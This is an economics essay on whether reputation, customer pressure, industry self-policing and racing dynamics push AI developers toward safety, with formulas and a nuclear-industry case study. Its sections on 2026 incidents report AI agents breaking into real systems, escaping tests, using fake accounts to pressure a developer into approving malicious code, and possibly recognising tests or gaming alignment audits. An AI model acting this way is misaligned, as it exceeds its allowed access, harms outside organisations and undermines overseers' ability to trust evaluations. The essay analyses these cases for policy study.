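Customers can reward a careful company by paying more for its product than for a rival's, without waiting for a court or an insurer to act. The company loses this extra amount, called a reputation premium, if customers catch it cutting quality. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than many workers of equal or greater skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981) cite Smith in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They analyse how large the premium must be when no court enforces a firm's promises and its managers don't value honesty for its own sake.

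### Why a careful firm needs a profit to lose

Suppose careful production costs 100 per unit and careless production 80, and buyers can't tell the difference before they buy. If competition pushes the price down to 100, a careful firm makes no profit. It could make 20 on each sale by switching to careless production, and it would give up no future profit when buyers found out, because careful production earned none. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms will always cheat at that price. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay more than 80, so the careful version disappears from the market, like the good used cars in Akerlof's example.

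At a higher price, the careful firm has future profits to protect. Let p be the price, c_H and c_L the unit costs of careful and careless production, r the interest rate per period, and d the chance per period that buyers detect the cheating. An honest firm earns p − c_H in every period, which is worth (p − c_H)/r today. A cheating firm earns the larger amount p − c_L, but only until buyers catch it and leave. The chance of getting caught works like extra interest, since both make later profits worth less today, so cheating is worth (p − c_L)/(r + d). Honesty pays at least as well if

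(p − c_H)/r ≥ (p − c_L)/(r + d)

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_H + (r/d)(c_H − c_L)

Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer learns of the cheating by the next period, so d is 1. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) also derives the premium that stops sellers from cutting quality before buyers notice. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), allows for buyers who fail to notice the true quality, and gives safety features as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase.

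With costs of 100 and 80 and an interest rate of 10% a year, the premium depends on detection as follows:

| Yearly chance of detection | Premium needed | Price |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2 | 102 |
| 50% | 4 | 104 |
| 10% | 20 | 120 |
| 1% | 200 | 300 |

Most buyers would pay 2% extra for a product they can trust, but few would pay three times what it costs to make. Reputation can therefore prevent faults that show up quickly but does little to prevent rare disasters.

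If buyers learn about carelessness only from accidents, a careful firm can also lose its reputation through bad luck. Suppose a careless firm has a 1% yearly risk of an accident, a careful firm has a 0.2% risk, and buyers abandon any firm that has an accident. The premium then has to be 255, because an accident is weak evidence of carelessness and even a careful firm might lose its profits.

Frequent purchases lower the required premium only for faults that customers notice quickly. If customers choose again every month, the interest rate per period falls from 10% to about 0.8%, and a fault they notice within the month requires a premium of less than 0.2. But a disaster with a 1% yearly chance has only about a 0.08% chance in a given month. Both r and d are about a twelfth of their yearly values, so the premium is still 200.

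### When the premium can be smaller

The premium also depends on how much the firm saves by being careless. If careful production costs only 1 more per unit, the premium needed at a 1% chance of detection falls from 200 to 10. A very profitable firm therefore has a reason to take cheap precautions even against rare disasters, if its customers would leave after one.

Klein and Leffler add that the incentive not to cheat depends on the gap between the price and the costs a firm could recover by leaving the market. AI developers can't recover the billions they spend on training models if customers leave, so their margin over the cost of running a model can discourage cheating even if the company makes a loss. This margin probably justifies many inexpensive safety measures, but it is less likely to justify delaying a model for months, which may cost far more than paying the staff who test it.

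Minimum standards can lower the premium too. If a regulator's standard raised the cost of making the cheapest legal product from 80 to 95, a firm could save only 5 by cutting corners, and the premium at a 1% chance of detection would fall from 200 to 50. Shapiro found that such standards help buyers who want high quality but can hurt those who would prefer a cheaper, worse product. The regulator would still have to detect firms that broke the standard.

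A good reputation can also bring growth instead of a higher price. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who can judge quality only imperfectly, even after using a product. High-quality firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. The market therefore selects for quality, but this depends on customers having bad experiences with careless firms, and they have very few when the harm comes from rare disasters.

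### What AI customers notice

A business customer will usually find out within days if an AI model gets facts wrong, writes code that doesn't run or refuses reasonable requests. A leak of the customer's data may take longer to surface, but the customer has every reason to investigate it. Developers can quickly lose customers over these faults, so even developers with modest profit margins have a reason to prevent them.

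Customers can't observe how likely a model is to help a stranger build a weapon, or to act against its developer's wishes when nobody is watching. A hospital that buys generic drugs can't see the factory's quality either, but it suffers when the factory fails. A company that uses a model to summarise contracts may get excellent summaries for years while the same model exposes other people to a serious risk. Even after a disaster, the company might stay with the developer if the summaries were still good. The formula assumes that detection drives customers away, so it overstates the effect of reputation when the harm falls on outsiders.

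Some precautions even make the product seem worse. A filter that blocks requests about dangerous viruses will also turn away some legitimate biologists, who notice the refusal but can't see any attacks the filter prevents. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed strong biological safeguards among measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei was answering a critic of the company and had a reason to emphasise its sacrifices. If he is right, though, customers weren't paying enough extra to cover the cost of these safeguards.

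Developers can also miss serious failures in their own models. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three similar incidents in July, but missed this one. It found the January incident in August, after noticing overlooked transcripts while preparing material for the testing organisation METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

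Anthropic had the transcripts and still took seven months to find the incident. Its customers had almost no chance of detecting it. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another problem the company was slow to find, an eleven-month gap in its filters that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

### What business buyers say they want

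Business buyers say they care about some kinds of safety. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a July survey of 3,003 American managers who influence business decisions. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% said accuracy and quality were very important when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, followed by legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors, at 52%. The analyst firm Futurum likewise found that 51% of buyers chose data handling and privacy as a criterion, while 45% chose price.

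Morning Consult's questions about past decisions are more informative than asking managers whether security is very important, because they can easily say yes without acting on it. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the previous year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, 49% mentioned better performance, and only 22% mentioned lower cost. These are still the managers' own explanations, and a better test would offer them two equally capable models with different prices and safety records.

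Buyers could also switch platforms. Only 27% of the largest companies relied on a single main platform, and 36% said they might replace a main platform within a year. This gives developers a real incentive to address buyers' concerns about data security.

But the security these buyers want mostly protects themselves. A company can insist that a developer keep the company's files private without asking whether the developer's models could help someone attack a power grid. Some customers want fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract rather than agree.

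Compliance may be a better way to get customers to protect outsiders. If the law requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, a customer's lawyers can ask for proof without understanding the tests or caring much about the risk. But this makes developers only as careful as the law requires.

Customers may not know whose model they are using. Microsoft Copilot, which 73% of the largest companies have approved or use, was built on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't identify who made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the maker bears only part of the loss. The chemical industry had a similar problem after Bhopal.

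### Grades for AI companies

An independent assessment could raise the chance of detection by giving customers information they can't observe themselves. The best-known attempt to compare companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence until 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mainly on public documents and news reports, and also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades. The overall score runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

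| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F |

"Existential safety" covers how well companies are preparing for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company did worse on existential safety than on information sharing. One would expect this pattern if companies put more work into what outsiders can see, though the experts may have judged existential safety more harshly.

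The gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's grades is large enough to reflect a real difference, but the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's may not be. A handful of experts set the grades and could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims or easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. For example, it couldn't assess companies' spending on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It says its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing better documents, and one with excellent safety habits but little documentation would score badly.

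Customers can at least see whether a company keeps its public promises. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. In the Morning Consult survey, which came after the Index, 64% of the largest companies still expected to spend more with their current AI providers. These customers may not have known about the pledges, or may have cared more about what the models could do for them.

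### What closer inspection can establish

METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims more closely than an index based on public documents can. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

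They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists some of the reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it removed nothing. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A customer who read all 186 pages of the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

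In November, METR published two more reviews after getting much more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

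That is a reasonable concern. Competition makes safety hard to demonstrate because the evidence that would best reassure customers may also help rivals build better models. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, which would help customers who trust it. To choose between developers, customers would also need similar inspections of the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a start, with a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

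### Has competition already made AI safer?

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has already pushed developers to make their models behave better. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour from a model. A second model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell substantially over 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

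Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the auditor gave his team "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number they could keep trying to improve. Rinehart connects this with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that societies become safer mainly by trying things, finding faults and correcting them, and he thinks stopping development would also stop this learning.

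Part of the argument fits the reputation theory well. Customers don't want a model that lies about finishing a task or flatters them into a bad decision, so developers gain by fixing these faults. A public audit could also help with less visible faults. If it raised the yearly chance of catching a careless developer from 1% to 50%, the premium in the example would fall from 200 to 4.

But better scores during a period of intense competition don't prove that competition caused them. Developers also employ many researchers who would work on alignment even if it didn't bring in customers. Rinehart excludes xAI from the improvement, although it faced the same competition.

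It's also uncertain what the better scores mean. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to the article, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

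In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Rinehart also accepts that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. His evidence is therefore good news about behaviour that auditors can measure, but it is a poor guide to failures that nobody has detected. Claude broke into a real system in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find out until August, after Rinehart had published his article in April.

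## What does one major accident change?

Customers can react only to failures they hear about, but a disaster that makes the news can affect a whole industry. The company at fault pays for damage and fines, loses output, and may lose some customers to rivals. People may also lose trust in every company that does the same kind of work, as they did with chemical companies after Bhopal. Governments may then impose new rules on the whole industry.

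Losing money and customers puts the company at fault behind its careful rivals. Public distrust and new rules hurt everybody, though not always equally. In an industry of n companies of the same size, the gap that opens between the company at fault and a careful rival is

gap = A + B + B/(n − 1) + (R_f − R_c)

A is the direct cost of the accident to the company at fault, and B is the profit that company loses, which its rivals share equally. The new rules cost the company at fault R_f and a careful rival R_c. The damage to the industry's reputation, D, costs each company the same amount, so it cancels out.

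Suppose one of ten companies has a major accident. The accident costs that company $500m directly, moves another $200m of its profit to its rivals, and costs all ten companies $400m each. New rules then cost the company at fault $100m, but they cost each of its nine careful rivals only $20m because the rivals already follow most of them. In total, the company at fault loses $1.2bn, while each rival loses $398m, even after gaining about $22m of the profit that moved. Each rival loses about $800m less than the company at fault, but all nine would have been better off without the accident. Together they could have spent up to about $3.6bn on preventing it without ending up worse off, so they have a strong reason to police the careless company if they can find a way.

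### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor's core to melt at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. People nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than two days of natural background radiation, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). But the accident led to billions of dollars in plant losses, cleanup costs and lawsuits, as *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) notes.

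The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, also lost most of the output of the undamaged reactor next door, which ran for only two months between 1980 and 1985. Most of the company's customers couldn't switch suppliers, because American electricity companies were local monopolies at the time. General Public Utilities stayed independent until another utility bought it in 2001.

The accident would have been hard to predict from the plant's earlier record. Among the 47 plants that David and colleagues studied, the undamaged reactor had the lowest estimated risk of an unplanned shutdown from 1976 to 1979.

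The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1984, companies cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have 200 more reactors today without the accident. This estimate is bold, since a study they cite found that 40% of all reactor cancellations came before it. Construction was already running over budget, and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

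The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), pushed for better control rooms and more training. It also inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of anything unusual.

### How nuclear companies came to police each other

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the nuclear industry changed after the accident. Before it, Rees writes, each company behaved like an "island unto itself". The title refers to the fact that an accident at the worst plant could now ruin the best one.

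In December 1979 the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects plants. By the end of 1980, every American company that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, describes how INPO worked by then.

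INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want managers to think that ticking every box made a plant safe.

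INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One former executive compared being congratulated there to winning an Academy Award.

INPO kept its grades secret from the public, much as the FDA does with its scores for drug factories. But those who saw the grades could act on them. Chief executives of other companies could press a weak company to replace its managers, or lend it experienced staff. The industry's mutual insurer charged the best plants lower premiums, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems.

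The system was also cheap. INPO's 2010 budget was $99m, slightly less than $1m for each of the 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about that much in a day.

### Did the plants become safer?

David and colleagues measured how the risk of unplanned shutdowns changed after Three Mile Island. Most of these shutdowns begin with a "scram", in which the reactor rapidly inserts its control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and can lead to other failures. The researchers examined 5,349 periods of operation at the 47 plants, adjusting for how recently each plant had refuelled and how long its last shutdown had been.

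The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). Risk fell significantly at 27 plants and didn't rise significantly at any. The plants with the highest initial risks improved most. Some of them had probably been unlucky in the 1970s, but that can't explain why the average fell by nearly half.

It's much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC was tightening its supervision in the same years, and both pushed for more training. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. Every plant faced both INPO and the NRC, so their effects are hard to separate.

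The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of what INPO could do alone. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described Peach Bottom's history in a letter that a senior executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant its lowest grade a year later. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but the plant kept running for another 15 months.

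The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut in March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Engineers hired to improve the operators' conduct had told managers about the problem, without result, and then gone to the NRC. Staff later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Zack Pate, who led INPO, did not credit it with the shutdown. His account is more convincing, because he was writing soon afterwards and had every reason to claim the credit for INPO.

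INPO had more influence once Peach Bottom was shut. It harshly criticised the company's management, and several top executives lost their jobs. Even so, David and colleagues estimate that in 1986–91 the risk of unplanned shutdowns at Peach Bottom's two reactors was only about 5% below the industry average from before Three Mile Island, while the risk at the average plant had halved.

### What competition did to nuclear safety

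In the late 1990s and early 2000s, parts of the United States opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales.

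In her summary of the research, Hausman (2014) reports fewer malfunctions that forced a plant to change its power output, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The reactors also produced more electricity. She suggests that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because they lost money whenever a reactor stopped. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 30-day shutdown costs the owner of a large reactor about $29m in revenue and saves little, since a reactor is cheap to run once built. A regulated utility was less exposed to this loss, because regulators set its prices to cover its costs.

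Competition therefore seems to have raised m, the gain a firm gets from safety investment even without an accident. How much safety improved is less certain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in a *Comment*. It is safest to conclude only that competition didn't make the plants noticeably more dangerous, as critics had feared it would.

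Hausman also warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. She thinks the result depends on a strict regulator, because an unsafe reactor loses its owner money only if somebody shuts it down. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to pay for repairs.

### Why other industries find this hard to copy

INPO had several advantages. It dealt with so few companies that their chief executives could all meet in one room. The companies used few reactor designs, so a lesson from one plant often applied to others. When they founded INPO, they mostly served separate areas and lost little by showing each other how they worked. The NRC could close a plant, and the insurer could refuse to cover a company that left INPO. According to the oil spill commission, by contrast, the success of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have depended more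 on peer pressure than on the threat of expulsion.

The industry could also survive Three Mile Island. The accident frightened executives into cooperating, but it left them with plants to run and money to spend. Over the next ten years, the number of operating reactors grew by two-thirds because companies finished many of the reactors they had already started building.

The oil spill commission wanted oil companies to create a similar institute, but saw that it would be harder. The oil industry had more companies and more varied technology, and those companies might not want inspectors to reveal their methods to competitors. Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but in most other ways it is closer to oil, because developers compete directly and treat their training methods as secrets. INPO borrowed many of its inspectors from its members. An AI company would take a real commercial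 risk if it let a rival's engineers spend two weeks studying how it trains and monitors its models.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, so they are at most a partial test of what a disaster would do. OpenAI disclosed the most. In September it described six cases of agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By mid-October the total had reached 19 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them.

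The best-documented case began on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there didn't notice the message until the next day.

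Other leading companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A Google Gemini model escaped from a test and entered the systems of three companies, as Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

The clearest known cost to OpenAI is that of its investigation, which Cross puts at $500,000 a day. If that's right, it is a lot for a security team but little compared with a frontier developer's revenue, which at Anthropic was about $90m a day.

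The effect on customers is harder to judge. Most contracts with AI companies are private, so outsiders would rarely learn that a customer had left over an incident. The Morning Consult survey of business buyers took place in July, before most of the disclosures. Total revenue wouldn't isolate the effect either, because it also depends on prices, new models and rivals' releases. A better test would check whether businesses that already use several developers' models moved spending away from a company in the weeks after it disclosed an incident.

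Share prices are little help in measuring what these incidents cost the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they disclosed them. Google's parent company and Meta did, but both are so large that an event study would probably miss the effect. If investors expected an incident to cost a $2tn company $1bn, its shares would fall by 0.05%, far less than they move on a normal day.

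The political effects are easier to see. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age adds that the breach strengthened the case for an AI safety law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027. Such a law would presumably apply to OpenAI's competitors too, so it would help a careful developer only if complying cost its rivals more, as in the example of the ten companies.

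### No obviously safer rival

Passengers who distrusted ValuJet could book with an airline that hadn't just had a crash, but a business that wants one of the most capable AI models can't avoid recent incidents the same way, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had them within a few months. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises businesses to limit what agents can do on their own and to prepare for failures. The advice is sensible whichever developer a business uses, but it treats the risk as a feature of AI agents in general. If buyers think the same way, an incident may make them more cautious about agents without making them change supplier.

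Buyers can't judge a developer's safety just by counting the incidents it reports. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year and finds 80% of them, while another has 30 and finds 10%. If both disclose everything they find, the first reports eight and the second three, so the more careful developer looks worse. A buyer who avoids the developer with more reports would be penalizing it for finding more of its incidents.

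Reporters and victims can correct this only occasionally. OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, so the public learned of it from Reuters (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). It's unclear how many of them would have noticed the activity themselves.

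Frequent incidents at all the leading companies could still persuade them to police each other, as nuclear companies did, but only if each believed that a rival's accident could badly damage its own business. An intrusion that a company can recover from within days may not convince them of that.

### When the first serious accident is too late

Companies don't always learn the right lesson, even from a frightening accident. BP had three dangerous accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000 and promised to learn from them. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery found many of the same weaknesses. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. BP had reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% over the previous decade. The oil spill commission concluded that BP had focused on the safety of individual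 workers and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

AI companies could make a similar mistake by fixing the failures they see most often while missing rarer and worse ones. Suppose recoverable accidents happen at a constant rate of u a year and irreversible ones at a rate of v, independently of each other. The chance that the first serious accident is irreversible is

v / (u + v)

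If u is 5% and v is 1%, the chance is one in six. If companies then cut u to 1% but leave v unchanged, the chance rises to one in two. They have made the world safer overall, but an irreversible disaster is more likely to arrive without a warning. More capable models could also make this more likely by raising v.

A disaster also does little to change firms' relative positions if nobody can tell which firm caused it. After Three Mile Island, everyone knew which reactor had melted and who owned it. If a terrorist group used an AI model to help design a virus, investigators might never find out which model it was, especially if the group ran a downloaded copy on its own computers. Victims would not know which company to sue, and customers would not know which one to leave. In the example of the ten companies, A and B would fall to zero. Public distrust and new rules would still cost each careful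 company $420m, and its lead over the careless one would shrink from about $800m to $80m.

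## How does a race to build AI first change the incentive?

When nobody can tell whose model caused a disaster, a careful AI company loses almost as much as a careless one. A catastrophe that wrecked the whole industry would have the same effect, even if everyone knew which company was responsible. AI companies also compete for a prize that may go mostly to whoever gets there first. A company that slows down is therefore less likely to win it, but is still harmed if a faster rival has an accident.

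In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The essay also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do, leaving all of them less safe than they would jointly choose. Economists and other researchers have modeled when competition leads to each kind of race.

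### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams start with different levels of capability, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest combined score for capability and speed wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021).

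Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a safe win by a rival is worth 1 − e, so e measures how much the team minds losing. In a simple version, suppose the leading team would avoid disaster with probability q and has a head start of Δ, measured on the same scale. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below q − Δ. It prefers to stay behind if

q − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·q, which means q ≤ Δ/e

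With a head start of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.4 before the second team gains by overtaking it, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the second team places no value on a rival's success (e = 1), the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams are level, both choose zero safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about everyone's capabilities can also increase it, since teams cut safety most when they know the race is close. But the teams in their model choose only once, while real companies can watch each other and change course.

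### When slowing down alone doesn't pay

Suppose two AI companies can each go fast or slow. The market leader will be worth $100bn to its owners, and the other company $20bn. At equal speeds each has an even chance of leading, so each expects $60bn. If only one goes fast, it has a 90% chance of leading. A catastrophe would make both companies worthless, and its probability is 30% if both go fast, 20% if one does and 5% if neither does.

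If both go fast, each company is worth $42bn on average (70% of $60bn). If both go slow, each is worth $57bn. But a company with a slow rival can raise its value to $73.6bn by going fast, and a company with a fast rival sees its value fall to $22.4bn if it slows down. Each company therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do. A rule that made both go slow would leave each $15bn better off.

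The next table differs from the last one only in how the companies divide the market's $120bn value. Each company still gets $42bn if both go fast and $57bn if both go slow.

| Value of leader and runner-up | Going slow against a fast rival | Going fast against a slow rival |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100bn and $20bn | $22.4bn | $73.6bn |
| $70bn and $50bn | $41.6bn | $54.4bn |
| $65bn and $55bn | $44.8bn | $51.2bn |

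When the leader is worth $70bn, each company does best by matching its rival's speed, so both could end up going fast or both going slow. To go slow, they would need some reason to trust each other, but neither would gain by breaking an agreement to do so. When the leader is worth only $65bn, each company does better by going slow whatever its rival does, so no rule is needed.

The companies wouldn't always want a common rule, though. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is only 2% if both go fast and 1% if both go slow, and going slow costs each company 5% of its value. Going slow would then reduce their combined value from $117.6bn to $112.9bn. If a catastrophe would also do $1tn of harm to outsiders, going slow would save them $10bn on average, but the companies would have good financial reasons to oppose the rule.

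### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in customers, data or technology that goes to the firm that releases first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of this advantage in AI. Users' corrections and unusual requests help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better model can use it to write code for the next one. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits.

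In one model, two companies each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. Each company can release its technology immediately, which shows everyone whether it is safe, or spend the first period on private tests whose results may be wrong. An unsafe release does great harm, and the company pays for only part of it. A company that releases early loses money on average in the first period but gains a larger market share later if its technology proves safe.

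Firms are more tempted to release early when their technology is similar. Releasing first matters mainly when both firms' models are safe, because a rival with an unsafe model drops out anyway. Both models are more likely to be safe when they share the same strengths and flaws.

For example, suppose an early release loses $50m on average, being first brings an extra $70m later if both models are safe, and private tests would reveal any danger without a release. Each model has an 80% chance of being safe. If the two risks are independent, both models are safe 64% of the time, so being first is worth about $45m on average and the company waits. If the models are always safe or unsafe together, both are safe 80% of the time, so being first is worth $56m on average and the company releases early.

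When private tests are unreliable, similarity between companies' models can instead delay release. A company can learn from a rival's release whether its own model is safe, while the rival takes the risk. Both companies may wait for each other, even when they would earn more in total by releasing together. According to Choi and colleagues, companies tend to release earlier than would maximise their joint profit when risk is low, and later when it is higher. If the risk is high enough, they hold back whether or not they compete.

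In the model, a company can have the incentive to choose the best release time for society without paying for all of the harm. Suppose a safe AI system would earn a monopolist $1bn and benefit customers by another $3bn, while an unsafe one would do $40bn of harm. If the monopolist had to pay for $10bn of the harm, it would bear a quarter of the cost and receive a quarter of the benefit, so it would release the system at the best time for society. Competition can still push companies to release too soon at this level of liability.

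Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model and prevent any further harm. When harm is irreversible, waiting for a rival to test the technology on the public is a much worse way to learn.

### More competitors and promises to go slower

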